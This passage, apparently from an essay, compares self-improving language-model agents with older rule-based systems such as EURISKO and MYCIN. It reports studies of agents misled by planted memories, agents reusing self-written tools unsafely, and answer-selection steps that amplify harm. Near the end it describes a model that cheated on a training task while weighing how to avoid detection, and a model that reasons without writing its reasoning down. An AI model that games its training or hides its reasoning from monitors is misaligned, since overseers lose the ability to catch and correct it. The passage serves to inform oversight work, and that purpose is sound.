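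Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of past experiences in which a bad habit had usually earned praise. One medical agent had records of success from reassuring patients and suggesting deep breaths, and it gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. Leading models followed the bad habit in more than 60% of cases with these memories and in none without them. Because the researchers wrote the memories, the result shows how strongly a misleading memory can affect an agent, but not how often agents form one.

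Agents also had trouble judging the tools they made. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. For example, a tool that unpacks ordinary files correctly may also let a malicious file overwrite the computer's passwords. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, rising to 76% for the worst model. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. A language model judged which outcomes were unsafe, so these figures depend partly on its judgement.

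The group of agents in the last row of the table shows how hard it can be to spot a problem by reading. An optimiser had set the group to make three independent attempts at each task and then choose the best answer. This looked harmless, but the last step tended to select more detailed answers, which do more harm when the request is harmful. The Darwin Gödel Machine had added a very similar step to its own code. Its benchmarks measured only programming, so they could not have revealed this side effect.

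### Readable rules and an unreadable interpreter

Like EURISKO, these agents write changes that people can read, and they can raise their scores without doing what their designers want. The main difference is what carries out the rules. EURISKO's heuristics ran on Lisp, which treats the same instruction the same way every time. A language model interprets an agent's notes and instructions, and people cannot fully predict how it will respond.

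The same text can therefore have very different effects with different models. When Zhang and colleagues ran their best SWE-bench agent with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the same code raised the result only from 23% to 33%. The misleading memories in the experiments by Shao and colleagues affected GPT-5 the least and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most. No one could have worked out these differences by reading the code or the memories. Davis had assumed that MYCIN's interpreter would stay the same, but an agent's owner may replace its model every few months.

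A language model can also make a bad rule less harmful. If an agent controlled the heating and read Rule 5, "If the room is cold, turn the heater on", it might shut the window first, because it has learned about windows from other text. The owner could not tell from the rule whether the agent would shut the window.

People can correct such an agent much as McCarthy hoped to correct the advice taker, by making statements to it. Shao and colleagues created 371 malicious samples by hiding malicious code in eight popular software projects in various ways. When asked to turn these samples into tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 2.7% of the time. After the researchers told it to assess each project's safety and refuse unsafe ones, it refused 68.5%. That is a large improvement from a simple instruction, but the agent still accepted nearly a third of the samples. In practice, an instruction to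 one of these agents is more like a user's request to EURISKO than like an edit to its code.

Supervisors therefore need to know how the model interprets its instructions, as well as what the instructions say. They can often read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, which summarizes work on turning activations into text, describes an earlier model that cheated on a training task. The descriptions of its activations showed that it was considering how to avoid detection. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI safety body, cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.
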